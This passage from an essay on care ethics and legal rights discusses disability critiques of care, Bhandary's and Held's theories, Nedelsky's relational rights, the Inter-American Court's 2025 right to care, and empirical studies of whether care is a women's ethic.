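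Noddings accepted that a woman may leave a man who abuses her, but described the woman as then acting under a diminished ethical ideal, as though leaving damaged her moral character. Claudia Card objected that some relationships ought to end, and that an ethic which treats ending them as a moral loss gives people too little help in resisting evil. Barbara Houston worried that if a woman's moral worth comes from caring for others, she has no reason of her own to insist on better treatment. MacKinnon's view that women value care because men have valued them for it makes this worry more serious.

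Noddings replied that carers must look after themselves if they are to go on caring. She also suggested surrounding an abusive husband with loving people who would not tolerate violence and who could help his wife see her own worth. That would be good where such people exist, but a judge can order a violent man out of the house even if all his friends take his side.

Gilligan and Kittay give a carer stronger grounds to insist on better treatment. Gilligan's mature carer includes herself among the people she cares for. Kittay's principle of *doulia* requires other people to support the carer, which gives her a claim to more than sympathy. Kittay also shows why a right to leave is not enough. A woman who looks after her father can hardly use that right unless someone else will take over, so she also needs a right to replacement care, which will cost other people money.

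### Care that takes control

Disabled people had reasons to distrust the word "care" before philosophers took it up. For much of the twentieth century, many of them lived in institutions where the staff decided when they got up, what they ate and whom they could see. In 1972 activists in Berkeley, California, founded the Center for Independent Living. By "independent" they meant that disabled people should direct the help they receive, not that they should manage without it. Ed Roberts, one of the center's leaders, was paralysed from the neck down by polio and slept in an iron lung, and he hired and trained his own attendants.

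In "Care or Empowerment?" (1997), the British writer Jenny Morris similarly argued that caring for disabled people had come to mean taking charge of them, and she wanted the state to give them money to employ personal assistants. A care agency may send someone to help a man into bed at eight o'clock because that suits its rota, whereas an assistant he employs can come at eleven. In "Reconciling Equality to Difference" (1995), the American philosopher Anita Silvers warned that replacing equality with care could worsen paternalism, meaning the overriding or steering of people's choices for their own good. Someone who lives on other people's goodwill also has to stay likeable, and may hesitate to complain.

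Care theorists can reply that an agency that ignores when a man wants to go to bed is giving bad care, because it fails Tronto's test of responsiveness. But a carer may be sure she is being responsive when she is not. If the man has a right to refuse, he can stop her without first convincing her that she has misunderstood him.

Kittay has a stronger reply, because her daughter Sesha cannot hire an assistant or tell one what to do. A movement that judges support by how much control the disabled person has will have little to offer someone like Sesha. She has rights too, but other people must claim them for her, and they need to know her well to judge what to claim.

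Rights can also fail someone who fully understands them. Elaine McDonald, a former ballerina who had suffered a stroke, needed help to use a commode at night. Her London council decided to stop paying for a night-time carer and to supply incontinence pads instead, although she was not incontinent. The council said the pads would keep her safe from falls, and they would also save about £22,000 a year. McDonald considered the plan an affront to her dignity. She lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2011 by four votes to one. The majority allowed the council to describe her need as safety at night, which pads could meet. Lady Hale, dissenting, started from McDonald's need for help getting to the commode. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that the council had violated McDonald's right to respect for private life, but only for about a year, before it had properly reassessed her needs.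 The court awarded her 1,000 euros.

### First, or only within reach?

None of the critics in this debate recommends that people think of their rights before anything else, though "rights first" could mean that. Simpson, in *Rights Thinking*, imagines a pure form of this outlook in which respect and resentment always overrule compassion and love. Waldron hopes that spouses will forget their rights most of the time, and his argument shows only that rights should be available. Williams goes somewhat further, because she wants her rights in writing on the first day, while everyone is still friendly.

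When a right conflicts with an act of care, however, it is sometimes not enough for the right to be available. It must also prevail over another person's idea of what is good for the holder, or it gives no protection. If a judge could refuse a divorce whenever he thought the marriage worth saving, nobody could rely on the right to leave. Similarly, a man does not really choose his bedtime if his carer has to approve it. The rights that must prevail in this way include protection from violence, the freedom to leave a relationship and control over one's own body.

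The same argument gives little support to other legal rights. The druggist's right to keep his stock does not protect him from a carer who exploits him or an official who wants to run his life. Neither Waldron nor Williams explains why that right should outweigh a dying woman's need for the drug. Their arguments also provide no special reason to preserve Bigan's freedom to watch Yania drown. Some critics would add that care is too vague for courts to apply, but that is a separate reason for preferring rules.

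### A fair division of care

Even a full set of protective rights would leave open who should do the caring. In *Freedom to Care* (2020), the philosopher Asha Bhandary tries to answer this within a revised version of Rawls's theory. Rawls asked what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, a test he called the "original position". In Bhandary's version, the imaginary representatives who do the choosing know that everyone needs care at some time, and that anyone they represent might be a dependent person or a carer.

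Kittay had suggested changing Rawls's theory in a different way, by adding the capacity to care to citizens' moral powers. Rawls had listed two, a sense of justice and the ability to form one's own idea of a good life. Bhandary objects that people with the most severe cognitive impairments may also lack the capacity to care, so the new power would leave out some of the people Kittay most wanted to include. Bhandary agrees with Kittay that care belongs among Rawls's "primary goods", the things he thought anyone would want whatever their plans, and adds receiving care to the list. She also keeps Rawls's view of persons as separate, because families and societies have often treated oppressed people's needs as part of someone else's.

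Watson, in her review of *Freedom to Care*, sets out the principles that Bhandary thinks the representatives would choose:

- Everyone should receive enough care to survive.
- Nobody should be worse off because they are a carer.
- Care work should not fall mainly on groups that are already disadvantaged.
- A small number of people should not do most of it.

Bhandary proposes checking a real society against these principles with an "arrow of care map", which records who gives care to whom. A map of a rich city might show many arrows running from poor immigrant women to wealthy families and few running back, even though every worker had signed a contract. Under the second principle, the company that dismissed a good employee because her father's dementia made her late would also have acted unjustly. Bhandary wants schools to teach boys to care for others. She also wants people to learn to examine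 their own values, so that a woman who has always done the caring can ask whether she wants to continue.

One of Watson's two objections is that calling Bhandary's theory Rawlsian causes confusion, because it changes Rawls's question so much. Rawls asked what principles would suit a just society whose members all complied with them, whereas Bhandary wants principles for an unjust society as it is now. This objection matters mostly to students of Rawls, since the name of a principle for sharing out care doesn't affect how good it is.

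Watson's other, deeper objection is to Bhandary's starting point. Bhandary's representatives begin by wanting enough care to survive, and Watson doubts that this minimal demand can support everything Bhandary builds on it. A nursing home could keep all its residents fed, clean and alive even if the staff never talked to them. If its workers were well paid and came from every part of society, the home might satisfy all four principles. Bhandary could raise the minimum, but she would first have to explain what people need from care besides survival, and care theorists have said much more about that than Rawls did.

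## The case for joining care and rights

Several writers have concluded that people need both care and rights. A nursing home can respect all its residents' rights even if the staff never talk to them, and a wife can look after her husband for forty years and have no claim on the house when he leaves. These writers disagree about how care and rights fit together. The philosopher Virginia Held assigns each to a different part of life. The legal scholars Jennifer Nedelsky and Martha Minow regard rights as a way of arranging relationships. Robin West, in her later work, argues that care and justice each fail without the other. In 2025 an international court declared that care is a human right.

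### A domain for each

In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Held treats care as the wider moral framework, within which people also need justice. Families have raised children for centuries with little justice between husband and wife, but no child would survive without care, and then there would be nobody to hold rights. Held also thinks that rights rely on a weaker form of care among strangers. People will not long respect the rights a government publishes unless they care what happens to their fellow citizens.

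Within this framework, judges should put rights first but also treat people humanely, while families and friends should put care first but must still meet the basic requirements of justice. For example, a father who beats his son cannot defend himself by saying that a family should run on love rather than law.

Held wants law to govern only a limited part of life. Lawyers learn to see two parties with opposing claims, which suits an assault or an unpaid debt but would poorly suit a mother and her teenage son deciding how late he may stay out. Held thinks many philosophers have wrongly treated the whole of morality like a court case, with general rules and an impartial judge. She discusses a teacher who is gifted at helping troubled children and has a young child of his own. If he reasons impartially, he may decide to give his pupils more time because he can do so much for them. He may instead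 go home because he cares for his own child. A liberal could defend going home with a rule that lets every father favour his own children, but Held thinks this misses the father's reason, which is his relationship with this particular child.

Many disputes, however, belong to both domains. A divorce, for example, is both a family matter and a legal one. Defenders of the marital rape exemption used to argue that the law should not intervene in sexual relations between spouses. Held can answer that safety from violence is a basic requirement of justice everywhere, but then she is deciding the hard cases mainly by her list of basic requirements rather than by her division into domains.

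*Judges* similarly holds that care in the full sense needs a personal encounter, so abstract rights have to take its place among strangers. It proposes that judges interpret those rights to resemble care, by asking what a caring person "would like to have done". The paper applies this approach to the American abortion cases, including those on public funding. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to pay for poor women to give birth but not for most abortions. The majority reasoned that the government had put no obstacle in these women's way, since it had not made them poor. A judge who took the paper's approach would also ask what use the right to an abortion was to a woman who could not pay for one.

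### Which relationships does a right create?

Held and Judges both assume that rights and relationships are different things. Nedelsky, a political theorist who taught law in Toronto, argued in "Reconceiving Rights as Relationship" (1993) and *Law's Relations* (2011) that every right shapes how people treat each other, whether or not lawmakers intend it. For example, a tenant whose landlord can evict her at a month's notice will hesitate to complain about damp, but she can complain more freely if he has to give her a year's notice.

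Nedelsky had earlier studied the men who wrote the American constitution. They feared that a poor majority would vote to take property from the rich, and she thought Americans had learned from this fear to picture rights as walls around the individual. She believed this picture was wrong about autonomy, because people learn to run their own lives from parents, teachers and friends, and can lose the ability if an employer or an official has too much power over them. Her view, called relational autonomy, is that people become and stay able to govern their own lives through supportive relationships. Lawmakers who accept it will sometimes build a wall, for instance to keep a violent husband away, but they will do so because of its effect on the relationship.

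Her method is a series of questions, which property illustrates well. *State v. Shack*, a New Jersey case from 1971, makes a good test. A farmer called Tedesco employed migrant workers and housed them on his land. Two men from publicly funded aid organisations drove in to see them. One wanted to help a worker who needed 28 stitches taken out, and the other was a lawyer with a client in the camp. Tedesco said the lawyer could see his client only in Tedesco's office, with Tedesco in the room. The visitors refused, and a local court convicted them of trespass. Nedelsky's questions apply to the case like this:

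1. **How has the law helped to create the problem?** Tedesco controlled the workers' wages and their beds. The law of trespass also let him control their visitors, so a worker with a complaint against him needed his permission to see a lawyer.
2. **What values are at stake?** The workers need medical help, legal advice and some privacy. Tedesco needs to run his farm without strangers disrupting it.
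3. **What relationships would promote those values?** The workers should be able to get help without asking the man they may need help against.
4. **How would different versions of the right affect those relationships?** An unlimited right to exclude people would keep the workers dependent on Tedesco. A right with an exception for their visitors would make them less so, at little cost to him.

The New Jersey Supreme Court recognized a property right with exceptions and overturned the convictions. Tedesco, the farm's owner, could ask visitors who they were and why they had come, but he could not shut out people bringing help or insist on listening in. He could still keep out ordinary trespassers.

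Nedelsky's questions explain well why this was a good decision. But the judges reached it eleven years before Gilligan published *In a Different Voice*, by reasoning that property rights serve human values. Judges therefore do not need an ethic of care to think about rights this way. Using the questions also requires deciding which relationships are good. A farmer might say that he looks after his workers like a father and that outside lawyers spoil the trust between them. Nedelsky would answer that a relationship in which one side controls the other's access to help does not foster autonomy. That is a good answer, but it relies heavily on the value of autonomy, which liberals like McClain and Nussbaum share.

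The method is also useful when judges have to choose between two kinds of right. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had made money from research on tissue taken from his patient John Moore, who had agreed to the operation but not to the research. The California Supreme Court refused to treat the cells as Moore's property, partly because researchers who later used them in good faith might then have been liable, but it let Moore sue the doctor for hiding his financial interest. According to LSE's *Book Review Care Ethics and Political Theory* (2016), Manning, a contributor to the reviewed collection, argues that the court should have considered whether the doctor had failed to care for Moore. A failure of care describes the wrong better than theft does, since Moore had trusted the doctor. But the judges had already partly recognised that failure through the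 doctor's fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty that the law places on people trusted with power over others.

### A claim on the community's attention

In "Interpreting Rights" (1987), Minow, a Harvard law professor, argued that a person who claims a right accepts that she belongs to a community with the people she is arguing against, and asks them to listen under rules they share. The claimant may lose, but a court has to hear her and give reasons, even if she is poor or unpopular. Minow called this an equality of attention. Rights in this sense give people a way to quarrel within a relationship, whereas Waldron's spouse seemed to end one by claiming a right.

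Minow's best-known example, in *Making All the Difference* (1990), is Amy Rowley, a deaf girl in a New York primary school whose parents wanted the school to provide a sign-language interpreter. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the school did not have to, because Rowley was getting some benefit from her lessons and moving up each year with her class. Minow thought both sides had treated deafness as Rowley's own problem. She suggested that the teacher could teach the whole class to sign and use both speech and sign in lessons. Rowley could then talk to the other children as well as follow the teacher.

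This is an attractive idea, and neither a right to an interpreter nor a private act of kindness would have led to it. But it would have taken time, since six-year-olds who have just begun to sign cannot follow a lesson that way, and Rowley needed to understand her teacher right away. The case also shows a limit of Minow's theory. Nine judges heard Rowley's parents' case, and she still did not get an interpreter, much as Elaine McDonald lost her night-time carer after a full hearing in London.

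### West's later view

In *Caring for Justice* (1997), West focused less on the separation thesis and more on what makes a good judge. She argued that judges who lack care will misuse the traditional virtues of judging, such as consistency and impartiality. Cahill, in a review also titled *Caring for Justice*, points out that West thought "justice must be caring if it is to be just", and the reverse. West did not want care to replace justice or rank above it.

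The *DeShaney* decision is an example of justice without care, since the judges applied a consistent rule about the limits of the state's duties to a boy the county knew was in danger. Cahill mentions an older example, Plato's *Republic*, where the ideal city takes children from their parents for the sake of justice.

West's example of care without justice is a woman who does most of the work at home because she is afraid of what will happen if she stops. She knows she does more than her share, but if she insists on fairness, the children may go without and the house will become filthy. She gives up earnings and comes to depend on the partner she serves, which makes her more afraid that he will leave. West called this a harm of "private altruism". Nobody forces the woman, and West thought this made the harm worse in one way, because fear had distorted her ability to consent to anything.

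Halley (2005), in *The Politics of Injury*, objects that West extends this fear to all women and leaves out women who injure men and men who nurture. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but the example still holds. A carer of either sex who cannot stop without harming a child is in a weak position, as Kittay had also seen, and being admired for their devotion does not change that.

West's formula is harder to use than her examples. If a decision must be caring to be just, justice and care can never really conflict, and a judge who thinks they do must have misunderstood one of them. The formula may give her a useful reason to look again, but it doesn't show which one she has misunderstood.

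### A human right to care

The clearest attempt to join care and rights in law comes from Latin America. In its advisory opinion *Opinión Consultiva OC-31/25* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, recognised a right to care. Argentina had requested the opinion in January 2023, pointing out that women in the region did more than three times as much unpaid work as men.

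Governments in the region had been moving this way through a series of agreements, which the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School traces back to the Quito Consensus of 2007. That agreement put care at the centre of gender equality. The Convention has no article on care, so the judges derived the right by reading together its articles on life, personal integrity, liberty, privacy, the family, children, equality and social rights. Courts had previously protected care piecemeal, for instance as part of a right to health, and the judges thought this left gaps, especially for carers. In an English press release, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025) called the result a "stand-alone" right.

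Everyone, the judges held, has a right to the time, space and resources they need to give care, to receive it and to look after themselves. They divided this into three parts:

- **Receiving care.** People who depend on others are entitled to enough care of good quality to live with dignity. They must also have a say in decisions about it.
- **Giving care.** Carers, paid or unpaid, are entitled to decent conditions. States must prevent and punish discrimination against people for taking on caring responsibilities, including at work.
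- **Self-care.** Carers and the people they look after are entitled to attend to their own well-being. One of the judges, Eduardo Ferrer Mac-Gregor Poisot, agreed with the opinion but thought this right should belong to everyone.

Much of this reasoning resembles care theory. The judges describe dependency as a normal part of every life, as Fineman did in her work on vulnerability. They hold that the state must support carers as well as the people they care for, which is very close to Kittay's *doulia*. The woman who lost her job because her father's dementia made her late would have a better argument under this right than under most discrimination laws, but a national court would still have to decide whether the company's lateness rule discriminated against carers.

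The judges also took account of what disabled people had said about care. They held that disabled people need "support" and not only "attention", and that states must treat them as rights holders, not passive recipients. According to the Court's official summary, *El contenido y el alcance del derecho al cuidado* (2025), care should increase a person's autonomy as far as possible instead of deepening their dependence. In *Advisory Opinion No. 31 The Right to Care and Persons with Disabilities* (2025), the Disability Rights Fund regards the move from institutions to community services as a shared goal of disabled people and carers. This is, at least in principle, a real change from the institutions that Ed Roberts and Jenny Morris fought.

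### Whom the right binds

The duties under the Convention fall on states. The judges also said that families, communities and businesses share responsibility for care, and that men and women should divide it fairly at home. But a father could not take his daughter to the Inter-American Court for failing to visit him, though he could complain that the state had left him with nobody else to turn to.

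States must carry out some of these duties at once and others gradually. The Court's president, Hernández López (2025), in *Voto concurrente de la jueza Nancy Hernández López*, sorted them more clearly than the opinion does. States must immediately stop discriminating, guard against risks to people's safety and make reasonable adjustments. They may introduce more expensive measures over time, such as parental leave, respite services and pension credits for years spent caring. She added that governments may not delay these measures at will. A state needs a public plan with targets, deadlines and a budget, and it must justify any step backwards. The Court declined to say how states should divide their spending, and it allowed them to use existing services if those are good enough.

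An advisory opinion does not decide a case between two parties and, according to the legal publisher Lexxion, lacks the binding force of a judgment. Such opinions still carry considerable weight in this system. The Court expects national judges and officials to check their own laws against the Convention as it has interpreted it, including in advisory opinions, a practice lawyers call conventionality control. IGSD's *Conventionality Control Memorandum* (2026) notes that national approaches to it are often inconsistent. The Court also said that its standards apply to every member of the Organization of American States, because they follow from the organisation's charter and its 1948 declaration of rights. The United States, which never ratified the Convention, does not accept that the declaration binds it.

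Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg agreed that a right to care exists, but she doubted that people could enforce all of it, even against states that have ratified the Convention. She began her separate opinion with Adam Smith, who explained that we get our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher and the baker but overlooked his mother, who cooked it. The majority had relied partly on Article 26 of the Convention, under which states promise to make progress on social rights as their resources allow. She read this as a commitment that the Court could supervise in general terms, not as a set of rights that an individual could sue on. States later signed a separate protocol that let people bring cases about only two social rights, education and trade union freedom, which they would have had little reason to do if people could already bring cases about all of them. The majority of the Court has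 taken the opposite view of Article 26 for some years, so her argument is unlikely to win there soon, though a government that does not want to pay for respite care may still find it useful.

It is too early to say how much effect the Court's opinion has had. Two months after it was published, Miriam Henríquez Viñas and Sabrina Ragone wrote in Verfassungsblog's *Caring for Rights* (2025) that national laws recognized the right unevenly, if at all. They expected lawsuits and reforms to follow. Some states had acted well before the Court did. Uruguay, for example, set up a national care system by law in 2015, so not all later progress in the region will be due to the Court.

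### What a right to care leaves out

Some of what people want from care cannot be owed to them as a right. If an aide sits with an old man only because a regulation requires twenty minutes of conversation, the man may well notice, and in Noddings's sense he has not received care. Michael Ignatieff made a related point in *The Needs of Strangers* (1984). He watched pensioners near his London home living on state benefits funded by taxes like his. He thought it was good that they did not have to depend on him personally, but he also thought they needed respect and fellowship, which a benefits office could not supply.

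The Inter-American Court avoids part of this problem because it defined the right mainly in terms of time, space and resources. Nobody can order an aide to be interested in the old man. But if her agency gives her fifteen minutes to wash him, dress him and make his breakfast, she cannot listen to him, however kind she is. A law that gives her forty minutes and a decent wage makes it possible for her to care about him, and many aides will. Laws that limit working hours support friendship and family life in the same indirect way.

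This reply removes only part of the difficulty. Once care is a right, officials have to measure whether people are getting it, and they will be tempted to count what is easy to count. McDonald's council did much the same when it reduced her need to safety at night. The Court's promise of spiritual and cultural well-being may be too vague to prevent this. Officials will make the mistake less often if they must meet Tronto's test of responsiveness and ask the person what she wants.

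Ines Ciolli, a professor of constitutional law in Rome, made a legal version of the complaint in a comment on the Verfassungsblog article. She warned against a "market of rights", in which judges keep creating new ones. She argued that a right to care is redundant if it repeats existing rights to health and equality, and may lead courts into unpredictable balancing if it is new. She would prefer legislators to create specific duties of care, or to treat care as a principle for interpreting existing rights. The example of the employee with the sick father suggests that the right is not redundant, since the older rights often gave her nothing. But Ciolli is right that a statute could define the employer's duties much more precisely, and the Court itself wants states to pass such laws.

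### A father who will accept only his daughter

Joining care and rights is harder when they conflict. Suppose a clear-minded man of 84 needs help to wash and dress but will accept it only from his daughter, who has looked after him for three years. She is exhausted and wants to go back to work. If she stops and he keeps refusing other help, he will be dirty and may become ill. A kind person might want to send in an aide despite his objections, or to persuade the daughter to continue. None of the theorists discusses this case, but their views suggest these answers.

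| | What should happen | Does the theory settle what yields? |
|---|---|---|
| Held | In court, his right to refuse and her right to stop come first. Within the family, she may owe him more than a court would enforce | Yes, once somebody has decided which domain the question belongs to |
| Judges | He keeps his right to refuse, and a judge asks what a caring person would want when deciding how far it extends | Partly, since the right survives but its limits are open |
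| Nedelsky | Look for an arrangement that lets both of them run their own lives | Not in advance |
| Minow | Both must get a proper hearing | No |
| West | A solution that sacrifices either of them is neither just nor caring | No |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | His care must respect his autonomy as far as possible, she is entitled to rest and work, and the state must help when the family cannot | Partly, since it favours his choices about his own care but does not rank his claims against hers |

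Nedelsky's approach is the best place to start. An aide might visit for a few weeks while the daughter is still there, until her father no longer sees the aide as a stranger. He may be refusing because the agency sends a different person every morning, in which case it could send the same one. Many conflicts of this kind would disappear if people looked for such arrangements early enough and had the money to pay for them.

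If he still refuses, somebody has to give way, and the argument for keeping certain rights first offers more help here than most of these theories. He has a right to control his own body, so nobody may wash him by force while he understands what he is refusing. His daughter is free to stop caring for him, so nobody may make her continue, however much he needs her. His right to refuse strangers does not entitle him to her labour. He may end up worse off than if one of them had been overruled, and the council should keep offering him help in case he changes his mind. His daughter can still come to lunch on Sundays, and may enjoy his company more when she no longer has to wash him.

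## Whether care is a women's ethic

Women do most of the world's unpaid work of looking after children, the sick and the old. Relational feminism, also called cultural or difference feminism, is a strand of legal theory that West helped to found. It holds that women also tend to think about right and wrong in terms of care. Some critics doubt that women reason differently from men at all. The legal scholar Angela Harris accused West of generalizing from some women to all women. MacKinnon accepted the difference but thought women had learned it from having little power. Others fear that employers and judges will use claims of difference against women, whether or not the claims are true.

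A critic cannot easily press all four objections at once. If women and men reason alike, for example, MacKinnon has nothing to explain.

### Measuring the difference

Gilligan had claimed that Kohlberg's scale marked women down and that a concern with care appears more often in women's reasoning than in men's. Psychologists could test both claims.

In "Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning" (1984), Lawrence Walker examined whether males score higher on Kohlberg's scale. He reviewed results from 108 samples of children and adults who had answered Kohlberg's dilemmas, and only eight clearly showed males scoring higher. In some of the adult samples where men did better, they also had more education or better jobs than the women. Walker's review removes one of Gilligan's reasons for suspecting the scale. It does not show that men and women think alike, because Kohlberg's scorers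 had nowhere to record concerns like Amy's, and a woman could score as high as a man and still approach her own problems as Amy did.

Jaffee and Hyde tested the other claim in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000) by combining many studies of care and justice reasoning. Women used care somewhat more than men (d = 0.28), and men used justice somewhat more than women (d = 0.19). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. For comparison, d for the height difference between men and women is well over 1.5.

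A d of 0.28 is easier to picture if one assumes that the scores of each sex form a bell curve of the same width. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

- **Overlap.** The two curves share 2Φ(−d/2) of their area, which is about 89 per cent.
- **A random pair.** A woman picked at random outscores a man picked at random with probability Φ(d/√2), or about 58 per cent of the time.
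- **Guessing.** Someone who tried to guess people's sex from their care scores would be right Φ(d/2) of the time, or about 56 per cent. Tossing a coin would give 50.

A small difference in averages produces a larger imbalance at the extremes. On the same assumptions, about two-thirds of the people in the top 2 or 3 per cent for care would be women, which may help to explain why the stereotype feels right to so many people. But it would be a mistake to use the average difference to predict how any particular woman will reason. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that their results did not strongly support the claim that women mainly use care and men mainly use justice.

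Later surveys have reached far more people with moral foundations questionnaires, which ask how much respondents value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2026) collected the differences between women's and men's care scores that earlier researchers had found.

| Sample | People | Women's lead on care |
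|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the website YourMorals.org, mostly American | 348,660 | 0.45 |
| A second international sample | 11,969 | 0.27 |
| New Zealand | 3,635 | 0.25 |
| Sweden | 2,282 | 0.21 |
| Mostly Western countries | 2,478 | 0.20 |
| International, with a revised questionnaire | 3,902 | 0.03 |

Zakharin and Bates do not state the unit, so these figures may not be on the same scale as Jaffee and Hyde's. The largest gap comes from people who chose to visit a website about their own morals. The smallest comes from the revised questionnaire, but the new wording cannot be the whole explanation for the small gap. Zakharin and Bates used the same questionnaire with about 830 Americans and 1,659 Britons, and found that women scored higher on care in both countries. The standardised coefficients were 0.17 and 0.16, equivalent to a d between a sixth and a third, depending on how they scaled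 the variable for sex.

Women in these two samples also valued equality more than men did, while men gave more weight to proportionality, the idea that rewards should match effort. So the women valued care without giving up fairness. Both sexes rated care at about 4 out of 5 on average, and many people scored close to the maximum. These high scores could hide differences among those who value care most, but they also mean that a typical man in these surveys considers care very important.

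Some other traits predict care scores better than sex does. In *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024) sorted 7,595 people by the balance between their empathy and their drive to analyse or build rule-based systems. This balance explained two to three times as much of the variation in care scores as sex did. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since a person who reports strong empathy on one questionnaire will probably report concern for suffering on another.

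Rating care highly is also different from reasoning from it. On one item of the original questionnaire, people rate how much they consider "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" when they judge right and wrong. Jake wanted Heinz's wife to live, so he could have given that item the highest rating, but he would still have treated the dilemma as a math problem in which life outranks property. Amy's answer was distinctive because she asked what would happen to the couple afterwards, which a rating scale doesn't record. Jaffee and Hyde's figures are therefore better evidence about Gilligan's claim than the much larger surveys.

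### Women on the bench

If women reason from care more than men do, women judges might decide cases differently. In "Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging" (2010), Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin looked for such a difference in the US federal courts of appeals, where three judges usually hear a case together. Democratic presidents had appointed more of the women, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They therefore matched votes by women with votes by men who had similar politics and backgrounds and were deciding similar cases.

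The comparison of male and female judges covered 13 areas of law, including abortion, disability and the death penalty, and showed a consistent difference only in sex discrimination. In those cases, male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely than female judges to side with the person alleging discrimination. Men also became more likely to side with that person when a woman sat on the panel with them.

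If women judges generally reasoned from care, the difference should also have appeared in disability and death penalty cases. Boyd and her colleagues thought instead that women know more about sex discrimination and that the men who sit with them learn from them. Laura Moyer and Susan Haire found support for this explanation in "Trailblazers and Those That Followed" (2015). Women were more favourable than men to plaintiffs in sex discrimination cases only among judges who had finished law school between 1954 and 1975, when women in the profession faced severe discrimination.

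Men's judgments can change with their experience as well. In "Identifying Judicial Empathy" (2015), Adam Glynn and Maya Sen compared appeals judges who had the same number of children. Judges with at least one daughter voted for the side that favoured women's rights more often than judges with only sons, and the effect came mainly from Republican appointees. Since parents rarely choose a child's sex, having a daughter is the likely cause. The finding supports the ethic of care more than the claim that care is a women's ethic, because it suggests that a judge can learn from a close relationship something he would not have learned from the law reports.

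A vote doesn't show how a judge reasoned, because a judge who reasons from care might reach the same result as a colleague who relies on precedent. In "Do Women Judges Speak 'In a Different Voice?'" (1993), Sue Davis examined written opinions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and found little sign that the women reasoned differently. But judges write opinions in a style that law schools teach to everyone, so opinions are among the least likely places to find reasoning like Amy's.

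### Which women?

An average for all women can conceal large differences among them. In "Race and Essentialism in Feminist Legal Theory", Harris (1990) defined gender essentialism as the idea that women share a single experience that can be described separately from race, class and sexual orientation. She argued that when feminists tried to describe this experience, they usually described that of white, heterosexual and fairly privileged women.

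West was one of Harris's two main examples. Harris objected that West had let the experience of mothers stand for the experience of all women, and had treated race as something to add later. West wrote that women value intimacy and fear separation from the people they care for. An enslaved mother in the United States had that fear too, but the law protected her owner's right to sell her child, so a theory of women's fears that starts with pregnancy and adds slavery afterwards misdescribes what she was afraid of.

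Even pregnancy does not give women one shared experience. Noonan, in *Theorizing Connection* (1992), argued that a single account of it was likely to reflect one culture's view. She also thought West had made motherhood look like the ideal form of connection, and so made abortion look like a woman's failure to adapt to it. West supported abortion rights, but Noonan feared this picture would weaken the case for them.

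Gilligan faced a similar question in October 1984 at a public discussion at the law school in Buffalo, New York, published as Dubois, Dunlap and colleagues (1985), *Feminist Discourse, Moral Values, and the Law*. An audience member asked what she would have found if she had grouped people by race or class instead of sex. Gilligan replied that her studies included Black women and that failing to say so in her book was a serious omission, because readers assumed everyone was white. Looking back, she noticed that she had often chosen Black women's words to illustrate how a person could combine justice with care.

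In another of her studies, of medical students, the women who focused most strongly on justice were Black. A white man had interviewed them, and she wondered whether this had made them think more about inequality. These were early impressions from a small number of women, but they suggest that a woman's moral voice may depend on where she is and who is asking, as well as on her sex.

Harris wanted feminists to keep using general categories but to treat them as tentative and expect to revise them. Franks (2014), in *I Am/I Am Not*, found her challenge recurring almost 25 years later in arguments about race and solidarity, on Twitter and Facebook as well as in universities. Her objection defeats a theory of what all women are like, but it is weaker against a claim about averages, provided that nobody mistakes the average for a description of each woman.

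### What powerlessness teaches

MacKinnon also spoke at Buffalo. She thought Gilligan's findings were accurate but said Gilligan had not asked why women held these values. Her own answer was that men dominate women. In her view, women prefer to negotiate because they lose open conflicts, and they speak up for care "because it is what we have been valued for".

MacKinnon illustrated this with Jake and Amy, saying that Jake wins if he does not listen to Amy, while Amy loses if she does not listen to him. Gilligan objected that "your definition of power is his definition", and MacKinnon answered that society operates by his definition, which was why she wanted to change it. Gilligan said that Amy was expressing very positive values. MacKinnon replied that they were feminine values, and that it infuriated her to hear them called Amy's own when women had never had the power to find out what their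 own values would be.

Both sides could explain the same behaviour. Gilligan described a four-year-old girl who wanted to play neighbours with a boy who wanted to play pirates. The girl suggested a game about a pirate living next door. Gilligan saw this as a creative solution that neither child had started with. An audience member thought the girl already knew she could not change the boy's game and was settling for a little space of her own.

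The historian Ellen DuBois complained that MacKinnon's theory was circular, because it defined men by their dominance and dominance as whatever men do. She also thought it made change look impossible, although women had won the vote. But researchers can test the theory. If powerlessness produces an ethic of care, men with little power should show it too. In "Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care" (1987), Tronto pointed to studies of Black Americans, men as well as women, whose moral views resembled the ones Gilligan had described. Gilligan's medical students contradict any simple version of the theory, since they belonged to two subordinate groups but talked mostly about justice.

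If MacKinnon is right, the gap between the sexes should also be smaller where women have more power. Mohammad Atari, Mark Lai and Morteza Dehghani, who ran the two largest surveys in the table, found in "Sex Differences in Moral Judgements Across 67 Countries" (2020) that the sexes differed more in countries with greater gender equality. This counts against her view, but people in different countries may compare themselves with different groups when they rate themselves, and the surveys measure only which values people endorse.

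Even if MacKinnon was right about the cause, it would not follow that care is a bad ethic. People who have lived under a dictator may value free speech because they went without it, and they are still right to value it. MacKinnon called Gilligan's values "nice values" and said everyone should have them. Her warning applies to a society where only some people do. Encouraging Amy to be caring without asking the same of Jake will make her easier to exploit, and calling her behaviour a women's ethic gives him an excuse not to do the same.

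### The Sears case

Many feminists believed that the fear that praising women's difference would harm them came true in a lawsuit against Sears, Roebuck, then the world's largest retailer. In 1979 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, accused the company of keeping women out of its best sales jobs, which involved selling expensive goods such as furnaces and refrigerators on commission. Milkman reports in *Women's History and the Sears Case* (1986) that first-year commission staff earned about twice as much as other salespeople.

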